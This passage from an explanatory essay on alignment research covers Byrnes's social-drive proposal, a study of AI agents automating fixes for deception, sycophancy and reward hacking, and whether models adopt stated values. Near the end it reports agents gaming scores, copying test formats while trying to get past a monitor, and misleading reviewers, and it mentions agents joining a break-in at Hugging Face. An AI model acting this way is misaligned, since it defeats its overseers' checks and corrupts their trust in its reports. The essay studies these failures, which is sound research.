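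On Byrnes's account, people don't gradually stop caring about those they never see because the circuit that learns to recognise other people's feelings updates only when simple detectors for faces, voices and touch indicate that someone is present. At other times $\alpha$ is zero for that circuit, but the circuit still responds to thoughts. Similarly, the imprinted gosling stops learning who its mother is but keeps following her.

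Nobody has built an AI like this, so there are no results. Byrnes believes that rewards based only on outward behaviour will lead to scheming, and that rewards based on thoughts are necessary but not sufficient. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he worries that an AI with human-like social drives might care about the wrong set of beings, that honesty and helpfulness among humans may depend on nobody being too powerful, and that long-term ambitions might eventually displace the AI's virtues.

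### Automating the search for remedies

Each of these methods has many variants, and researchers need a long time to try them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes giving this work to AI agents. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one problem at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or reward hacking, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities.

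The score for each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method that only exploits one badly designed test therefore gets no credit.

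The agents made progress on all ten problems and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

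For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The best human proposal was also much closer to the agents' best than the human average was.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

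The check on abilities was fairly weak, since it could miss a drop of 10 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

More fundamentally, the agents could only work on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose answers people can't easily check. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone.

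### Understanding a value and holding it

Most of the evidence in this section is open to Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that a model can learn what good friends say without becoming a friend. A model that has read thousands of pages on honesty will know which of two options an honest AI would choose, so a two-option test can't show what the model would do when dishonesty would benefit it.

Kutasov and colleagues recognise the risk that a model will memorise the constitution without adopting it. They found that models which remembered more of it also blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had partly adopted its content. That may be right, but the same documents could have taught the facts and improved the behaviour separately. The researchers also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This difference remained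 in Claude Opus 4.5, so at least some of what the model had learned was knowledge about a character called Claude that it didn't fully apply to itself.

The automated researchers provide a better test, because they had a job to do and could gain by breaking the rules. Anthropic says it has used these teaching methods for every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.8 was presumably trained with them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent ran the same method again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it copied the format of a test into its training data while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that the rules didn't allow. Some attempts fall into more than one group.

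The agents that disguised their plans can't have misunderstood the rule, since they were working out how to make a forbidden method look acceptable. They also understood honesty well enough to train it into other models. On those occasions, their tendency to pursue a high score was stronger than any concern they had for honesty. OpenAI's models went further outside their instructions in 2026, when hundreds of agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, but that isn't evidence about the effects of Anthropic's constitution.

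The cheating doesn't prove that the models hold no values. Many people value honesty but still lie when enough depends on it, and the monitor found no cheating in the other 97.6% of attempts. But an attempt without cheating is informative only if the agent had noticed that cheating would help, and nobody counted how often that happened. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.
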